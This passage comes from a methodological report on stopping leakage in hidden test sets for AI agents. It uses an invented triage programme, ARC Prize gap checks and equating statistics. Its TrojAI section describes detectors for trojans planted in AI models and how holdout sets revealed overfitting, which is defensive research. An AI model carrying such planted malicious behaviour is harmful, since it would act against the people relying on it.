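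This doubles the work of writing templates, though the experts answer no more probes than before. It also makes the final less precise. If an agent's accuracy typically varies by 15 points from one family to another, its average over four families has a standard error of at least 7.5 points. All teams face the same four families, so comparisons between teams should be less affected.

The families have to differ in substance. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a practical test for this. Two games are probably too similar if one program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. A triage team could ask whether one short instruction, such as "treat heavy bleeding first", would answer both templates. Making original scenarios takes a lot of work. ARC Prize set up its own game studio, where thinking of new games was often harder than programming them, and had ten members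 of the public try each one.

New authors help because writers repeat themselves without noticing. They should work from the definition of the population, not the old templates, or they will copy the previous authors' habits. The programme has to train them, and their scenarios may be easier or harder than the previous ones, so the evaluation team needs a way to distinguish the effect of changed difficulty from that of leakage.

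The easiest way to check the generator as a whole is to test agents on a few hand-written scenarios. With 40 independent scenarios, the standard error for an agent that gets 70% right is about 7 points. A test of that size would reveal the fall in the first agent's score in the table, from 90% to about 50%, but could easily miss the third agent's fall from 80% to 70%. The evaluation team should therefore use these scenarios to look for large failures and leave the results out of the ranking.

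Keeping the generator private slows the teams down, but they can infer much of it from its output. Anyone with 33 examples of a template can compare them to see which words change. Releasing a retired set also exposes every template that the next draw will use. If the evaluation team wants to publish full results after each final, it should also retire the template families in that set.

### The case for a public generator

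Some evaluators would rather publish the generator so that outsiders can use the code and the seed to recreate a test and check the results. Publication is also fairer to newcomers, because a team that has taken part in four rounds knows the templates well even without seeing the code, and a private generator preserves that advantage.

Outsiders also find mistakes that the designers missed. The GSM-Symbolic study stated that its range of numbers didn't increase significantly, and Długosz and colleagues could show otherwise because they had the questions. Similarly, Langosco and colleagues were able to move the coin because they could change the game's code.

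The main objection is that developers will then practice on the generator itself. This matters less if the generator covers nearly everything a medic might face, since practicing on it would amount to practicing triage. It matters a great deal with only twelve templates, particularly if the experts' answers are public too.

A programme can make this choice separately for each template. It can publish the families it uses in dry runs from the start, so that every team has the same practice material, and keep the families for the finals private until it has used them. Once it retires the finals families, it can release their code and seeds so that outsiders can rebuild each final and new teams can study the same scenarios as the old ones.

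## Telling leakage from a change in difficulty

Suppose the evaluation team in the invented programme draws 400 new scenarios and runs one team's frozen agent on both the old and new sets. The agent gets 78% on the old set and 66% on the new one. Its developers had several rounds of feedback on the old set, so leakage may have inflated the 78%. But the new scenarios may just be harder. The programme manager should trust the 66% if the old set leaked, but has to adjust it upward before comparing it with earlier results if the new set is harder.

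A frozen baseline, an agent that nobody changes between rounds, can help distinguish leakage from a change in difficulty. Its developers never used feedback from the old set, so leakage can't have raised its score there. Suppose the baseline gets 60% on the old set and 56% on the new one, so the new scenarios appear to be about 4 points harder. The team's agent lost 12 points, 8 more than the change in difficulty explains. Below, "the excess drop" means these 8 points.

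The evaluation team has to run the same version of the developers' agent on both the old and the new scenarios. If it compared last year's version on the old scenarios with this year's version on the new ones, the result would also reflect whatever the developers changed in between. Running the current version on the old scenarios takes computing time but no expert time, because the evaluation team already has the answers.

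### Could chance explain the drop?

The excess drop combines four scores, each with its own sampling error. If the four are independent, its standard error is

√((0.60 × 0.40 + 0.56 × 0.44 + 0.78 × 0.22 + 0.66 × 0.34) / 400)

or about 4.7 points. With 95% confidence, the true excess lies somewhere between −1 and 17 points, so the result suggests leakage but doesn't settle the matter.

With 1,000 scenarios in each set, the standard error would fall to 3.0 points. But the evaluation team can only enlarge the new set, because scenarios added to the old set now would not have leaked. Even with unlimited new scenarios, the 400 old ones would leave a standard error of 3.2 points.

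Comparing the agents scenario by scenario makes better use of the existing data. Both agents faced the same scenarios and probably found many of the same ones hard, so part of the luck in their scores is shared and cancels out when the evaluation team subtracts one score from the other. If their results were unrelated, they would differ on about 180 or 190 of the 400 scenarios in each set. If they differ on only about 97, the correlation between their results is roughly 0.5 and the standard error falls to 3.3 points.

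The evaluation team can also match the scenarios by generating, for each old one, a new twin with the same template and injuries of similar severity. The last row of the table is based on an assumed correlation of 0.3 between the tested team's advantage over the baseline on an old scenario and its advantage on the twin.

| Comparison | Standard error | 95% range for the excess drop |
|---|---|---|
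| 400 scenarios per set, four independent scores | 4.7 points | −1.2 to 17.2 |
| 1,000 scenarios per set, four independent scores | 3.0 points | 2.2 to 13.8 |
| 400 per set, the two agents compared on each scenario | 3.3 points | 1.5 to 14.5 |
| 400 matched pairs, the two agents compared on each | 2.8 points | 2.5 to 13.5 |

If a twin is so similar to the old scenario that developers who know the old one can also answer the twin, leakage raises both scores equally and the excess drop that would reveal it disappears.

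### Which agents make good baselines

Subtracting the baseline's loss assumes that harder scenarios lower every agent's score by the same number of points, which is only roughly true. AlexNet, for instance, lost about 2 points more than the best model on the new ImageNet photographs, although Recht and colleagues found little sign that reuse was the cause. A difference of a point or two between a weak agent and a strong one may therefore not be a sign of leakage.

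A baseline can also be the wrong kind of agent. In 2024, ARC Prize added a "semi-private" set of puzzles, which it never publishes but does send to the companies whose models it tests. To calibrate the set, it reran programs that had won earlier competitions. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports that icecuber, the 2020 winner, solved 39% of the public evaluation puzzles but only 17% of the semi-private ones. With 400 public and 100 semi-private puzzles, chance can't plausibly explain a gap of 22 points. Yet a newer system by Ryan Greenblatt, which has a language model write and refine programs, scored 42% on the public puzzles and 43% on the semi-private ones. If the public puzzles were easier, they were much easier for icecuber's method than for Greenblatt's.

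ARC Prize suspected that the public set was easier but couldn't say why. It listed small samples, contamination of the language models, overfitting to public examples and uncalibrated difficulty as possible causes. Icecuber's scores couldn't settle the question because its developer was free to study the public puzzles while writing it. To separate leakage from a change in difficulty, a baseline has to stay unchanged and be built without knowledge of either set.

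The team's first-round agent is often the best choice for this comparison. Its developers froze it before they received any score, and it probably resembles their current agent, which makes the comparison fairer and more precise. The evaluators need permission to keep it and a local copy of any language model it uses. Adding two or three other agents, at least one of them about as strong as the leading teams' agents, guards against relying on one that performs unusually on the new scenarios. If an agent's answers vary from run to run, the evaluators should average several runs on each set.

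### Keeping scores comparable between rounds

Programme managers also want to know whether this year's 73% is better than last year's 70%. Testing organizations make such scores comparable with an adjustment called equating. With one baseline, the simplest version takes the points the baseline lost on the new set and adds them back to every score on that set. In the example, an agent's 66% on the new set becomes 70% on the old set's scale.

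Linear equating also allows for a difference in spread. Jones (2025), in *Linking or Equating Scores*, gives the formula for converting a score x on a new test X to the scale of an old test Y:

y = μ_Y + (σ_Y / σ_X) × (x − μ_X)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores on each test. Suppose five frozen baselines average 60% on the old set with a standard deviation of 12 points, and 56% on the new set with a standard deviation of 10. An agent scoring 66% on the new set is 10 points above the baselines' average. The formula scales that distance to 12 points, which puts the agent at 72% on the old scale. Its excess drop from 78% is then 6 points, not 8.

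Jones considers the method defensible when the scores on the two tests come from randomly equivalent groups. Five agents that take both sets easily meet that condition, but they give only a rough estimate of the ratio between the spreads of the two sets of scores. Adding a constant to the scores is safer unless the spreads clearly differ.

A programme with a pass mark can use the formula in reverse to find the equivalent mark on the new scenarios, as Pearson's *Formula for Equating* does for a new form of an exam. If the pass mark was 70% on the old scenarios, it becomes 56 + (10/12) × (70 − 60), or about 64%, on the new ones.

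*Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 11* (2026) lists several designs, including the single-group design, in which the same people take both forms of an exam. Exam boards rarely rely on this design because people get tired and may learn something from one form that helps with the other. An agent that starts each run with no memory of the last one doesn't have this problem. The evaluation team needs another method only when it can't rerun the earlier agents, perhaps because a team has left the programme or a provider has withdrawn a language model.

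### Anchor scenarios and how they leak

The evaluation team can include some of the same scenarios, called anchors, in both the old and new sets. *equate Package Vignette*, the manual for a statistics package, explains that anchors give a common measure of ability for two groups, which lets the analyst separate a difference in ability from a difference in difficulty. Suppose last year's agents averaged 64% on the anchors and 65% on the other scenarios, and this year's average 70% and 66%. This year's agents scored 6 points higher on the anchors but only 1 point higher on the other scenarios, so the new scenarios are probably about 5 points harder than the ones they replaced.

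This reasoning fails if the teams have learned the anchors. Suppose two of the five teams know them and gain 15 points each on them, while nobody has improved and the new scenarios are as hard as the ones they replaced. The average on the anchors rises by 6 points. If this rise is treated as a gain in ability, the new scenarios appear to be 6 points harder, and 6 points are added to every team's score, including those of the three honest teams. Jurich, DeMars and Goodman (2012) found this effect in *Investigating the Impact of Compromised Anchor Items on IRT Equating*, where simulated cheating raised the equated scores of the whole group that took the compromised form.

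Anchors are the scenarios most exposed to leakage, because they stay in use when the evaluation team replaces everything else. There are also few of them. Test designers often recommend that anchors make up at least a fifth of a test, which is 80 scenarios in a test of 400. If only six bits leak about a set of 80, the formula for the leakage budget gives a margin of 22 points.

The evaluation team can protect the anchors by leaving them out of the reported score, so that the score reveals nothing about them directly. It can also give different teams different anchors. A leak then affects only some of the anchors, and the evaluation team can check whether the others give the same answer. Exam boards may use this arrangement for security, and Benton's *Simultaneous linear equating for scenarios with optional test versions* extends linear equating to it.

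The evaluation team should also look for anchors that seem to have become easier. Li (2012), in *Examining the Impact of Drifted Polytomous Anchor Items on Test Characteristic Curve*, notes that testing organizations often remove anchors whose difficulty has drifted. Removing too many is a problem if the remaining anchors no longer resemble the test as a whole. With only five teams, the evaluation team can't reliably judge single scenarios, but it can compare groups of them, such as the anchors that appeared in a dry run and those that didn't.

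In a triage programme, the standard can change as well as the scenarios, and anchors can also help detect this. If new experts join the panel, the evaluation team can ask them to answer 40 old scenarios without seeing the previous answers. If the new experts often disagree with their predecessors, agents that match the old answers will lose points on the new set even if nothing leaked and the new scenarios are no harder.

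### Item response models in outline

Large exam programmes often model each answer instead of comparing averages. In the simplest item response model, the probability that a test taker gets a question right is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is the test taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty. Analysts estimate both from a table of right and wrong answers, and use the anchors to put old and new questions on one scale.

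The model accounts for unequal losses near the top of the scale. If all the scenarios in a set were equally difficult, a baseline drop from 60% to 56% would mean that b had risen by about 0.16. An agent at 78% would then fall to about 75%, a loss of 3 points instead of 4, and the excess drop in the example would be 9 points.

A small programme will struggle to fit such a model. *IRT Equating using mirt*, a tutorial, warns that estimates of the link between two test forms can be rather noisy even with 10 anchor items and 500 simulated students. An evaluation team might have only ten agents, and if half get a scenario right, the standard error of that scenario's success rate is about 16 percentage points. The simple model also assumes a single scale of ability, but agents that imitate medics with different values may disagree without any of them being better. For most programmes, running frozen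 baselines on both full sets will be more useful.

### TrojAI's second holdout

In TrojAI, a programme run by the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), teams built detectors that estimate the probability that an AI model contains a trojan, or planted malicious behavior. NIST kept the test models secret, but each team could submit a detector roughly every 12 hours and see its score. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) say in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* that this allowed a sort of "manual gradient ascent", in which developers could repeatedly adjust a detector in whichever direction raised its score. NIST therefore kept a second hidden set, the holdout, and compared scores on the two.

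The evaluators looked for overfitting most closely in the fourth round, which had 1,007 public training models, 288 test models and 288 holdout models. They ran the submissions on all three sets and plotted the scores over time for several teams. Detectors often did better on the public models than on the hidden ones, but they did not do significantly better on the test models than on the holdout models. Reese and colleagues conclude that the teams were not overfitting to information from their test runs.

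One team's history shows why the second hidden set, the holdout, was useful. Its second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the public models but poorly on both hidden sets. The fifth did worse on the public models but better on both hidden sets, and met the round's target. If the developers had been fitting the test models, the test score would have risen but the holdout score would not have.

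This is reassuring about repeated submission, but it comes from one round and a few teams. The comparison could also have missed a modest effect. If NIST had scored the detectors by accuracy, the gap between the two hidden sets would have a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points for a detector that classified 90% of models correctly.

The evaluators found a different weakness when they ran detectors on models from other rounds. One team's detectors from the third round did well on that round's models and poorly on those from the second and fourth. The holdout couldn't have revealed this, because NIST had built it the same way as the test set. The teams had specialized in the kind of model each round contained, much as a triage team can learn a generator's templates. Some teams' detectors did generalize more widely with each round.

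TrojAI kept no holdout for five of its 27 datasets, including all three made from large language models, probably because those models were expensive to produce.

### ARC Prize's gap checks

For its 2024 public leaderboard, ARC Prize tested each leading system on 400 public and 100 semi-private puzzles. According to *ARC Prize 2024*, it considered a score overfit if the two results differed by more than 10 points. One of the seven listed systems, from a team led by Ekin Akyürek, exceeded that limit, scoring 62.8% on the public puzzles and 47.5% on the semi-private ones. The other six scored about 3.6 points higher on the public puzzles on average. With that average as a rough baseline, the Akyürek team's 15.3-point gap was about 12 points larger than expected.

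The 10-point limit is reasonable for sets of that size. If both sets were equally hard and a system could solve half of each, the gap would have a standard error of about 5.6 points and would exceed 10 points by chance about 7% of the time.

ARC Prize now uses a different limit for each version of the benchmark:

| Version | Expected difference | Largest acceptable gap |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Higher scores on the public puzzles | 10 points |
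| ARC-AGI-2 | Nearly equal scores | 3 points |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Higher scores on the semi-private games | 15 points |

The 3-point limit looks too strict. The semi-private set for ARC-AGI-2 has 120 puzzles, so a score of 73% has a standard error of about 4 points. If the puzzles were random draws, a system unaffected by leakage would fail the check nearly half the time, even if its public score had no sampling error. Matching the difficulty of the two sets should reduce the variation, but probably not enough.

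A gap of this size is weak evidence of leakage because it can have other causes. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports 76.1% on the public puzzles and an official 72.9% on the semi-private ones, which was the highest verified score at the time. Land attributes the difference partly to an ordinary loss on unfamiliar puzzles. But the official run also used a privacy mode that disabled some of the language model's tools, and many requests failed because OpenAI's service was unstable. To measure leakage, an evaluation team has to run the agent on both sets in the same way, preferably in the same week.

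ARC Prize also tracks the gap between public and semi-private scores over time, and treats a narrowing gap as a warning sign. Models may do better on the public puzzles because those are fully exposed. If the semi-private set gradually leaked, scores on it would rise toward the public scores. This check becomes less informative as scores approach 100%. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, reports a best rigorous result of 93.0% on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private set, so the public score can be at most 7 points higher.

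Outsiders can seldom compare public and private scores. The survey found drops of 10% to 20% from public to private sets, but only 13 of its 66 papers reported both scores. Developers with a large gap have a reason not to publish it, so the true average drop may be larger.

Comparing two similar sets cannot detect what developers have learned about both, such as the format of ARC's early puzzles. ARC Prize responds to exposure partly by releasing a new version of the benchmark about once a year, without waiting for a score gap to appear.

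### Keeping a reserve

Evaluators who discover a leak shortly before a final may not have time to generate new scenarios and collect the experts' answers. A finished reserve set that no team has seen solves this problem. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, November 2026), a test of Thai legal knowledge, divides 1,670 questions based on court decisions into 500 for a secret test, 498 for public practice and 672 held in reserve to replace the secret test if it leaks.

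Akarajaradwong and colleagues drew the secret and public sets by the same procedure and ran 13 language models on both. On a 10-point scale, a model's two scores differed by 0.05 on average and by 0.16 at most. These figures indicate how much the scores differ when a model hasn't trained on the public questions. The researchers say that a new model that scores far higher on the public set than on the secret one has seen the public questions.

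The reserve is less well matched. The test takes 29 or 30 questions from each of 17 areas of law, and the public set is divided the same way. Eight of those areas have fewer than 87 questions, so they can't supply three sets of 29. Securities and finance has only 56, and the first two sets must have used nearly all of them. If the reserve replaced a leaked test, it would cover a different mix of law, and that alone would change the scores. An evaluation team should draw its reserve at the same time as the set it may replace, by the same rule and in the same proportions.

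Evaluators can also use a reserve to measure leakage before they need it as a replacement. They run the teams' frozen agents and the baselines on it and don't report the scores. The teams learn only what they can infer from the evaluators' later decision to keep or replace the current set, which is one bit of information. The agents have to run on the evaluators' own computers, or a team could save the scenario text.

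If the evaluation team also has scenarios from new template families, it can distinguish between two kinds of leakage:

| Excess drop on the reserve (same templates) | Excess drop on new template families | Likely explanation | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The teams have learned about the particular scenarios | Replace the set |
| No | Yes | The teams have learned the templates | Write new templates |
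| No | No | No leakage large enough to detect | Keep the set, if the log allows it |

### A rule for replacing a set

The bit count limits how much damage leakage could have done, while the excess drop estimates how much it did. Each can miss something that the other catches. The evaluation team in the invented programme could therefore commit to replacing its hidden set before the next round if any of these conditions holds:

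- The next report would take the number of bits revealed to any team above the budget of 20.
- Disclosed features, or scenarios that a team may have saved, affect more than a tenth of the set.
- Any team's excess drop on the reserve is more than 2.3 standard errors.

The threshold of 2.3 standard errors accounts for five comparisons, one for each team. Any one team's agent would exceed it by chance in about one test in a hundred, so the risk of a false alarm across all five teams is about 5%. In the example, the excess drop of 8 points is 2.4 standard errors if the evaluation team compares the agents scenario by scenario, and 1.7 if it treats the four scores as independent. The evaluation team should choose the method before it sees the results, because the choice can determine whether a drop exceeds the threshold.

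A small gap doesn't justify exceeding the budget, because with a standard error of 3.3 points, a true excess of 8 points would trigger the third condition only about half the time. If the condition is met, the evaluation team should replace the set and stop citing scores from its later rounds as evidence of how good the agents are.

The sample log from the first dry run already meets the second condition because it includes the enemy casualties, so that set would have to be discarded regardless of the results on the reserve.

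With more careful feedback, one set could last all three dry runs. The following calendar assumes that each phase takes a year and that teams don't share their scores. The dry-run set and the reserve each have 400 scenarios from the same twelve template families. Each final has 200 scenarios from four new families.

| Month | Event | Scenarios | What the evaluation team does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preparation | Dry-run set and reserve | Writes down the rule, freezes the first baselines and runs them on both sets |
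| 5 | Phase 1 dry run | Dry-run set | Gives each team its score to the nearest 5 points, freezes its agent as a further baseline, runs it on the reserve and applies the rule |
| 9 | Phase 1 final | 200 new scenarios | Reports exact scores, compares drops with the baselines' and releases the scenarios with answers |
| 17 | Phase 2 dry run | Dry-run set, or the reserve if the rule required a change | Reports rounded scores, repeats the reserve check and applies the rule |
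| 21 | Phase 2 final | 200 new scenarios | Same as month 9 |
| 29 | Phase 3 dry run | Whichever set is in use | Reports rounded scores and repeats the reserve check |
| 33 | Phase 3 final | 200 new scenarios | Reports exact scores, then releases every set |

In month 5, nobody has yet had feedback on the dry-run set, so a large gap would suggest that someone had obtained the text or that the two sets weren't equally hard to begin with. The baselines' results from month 1 should show which explanation is right.

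Three scores rounded to the nearest 5 points reveal about 13 bits, and two decisions to keep or replace the set reveal 2 more. This leaves room for four reviewed answers to teams' questions, at one bit each. Detailed feedback comes from the released finals, so developers get only a rounded score from the first dry run. If the teams did pool their scores, the first dry run alone would reveal about 22 bits, and the evaluation team would need a new set for each dry run.

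The plan uses 1,400 scenarios. If each of five experts spends two minutes per scenario, the work takes about 233 hours, compared with 400 hours for writing 400 new scenarios every round. If the rule requires retiring the dry-run set, the reserve replaces it immediately, and the experts have to spend another 67 hours on a new reserve before the next check.
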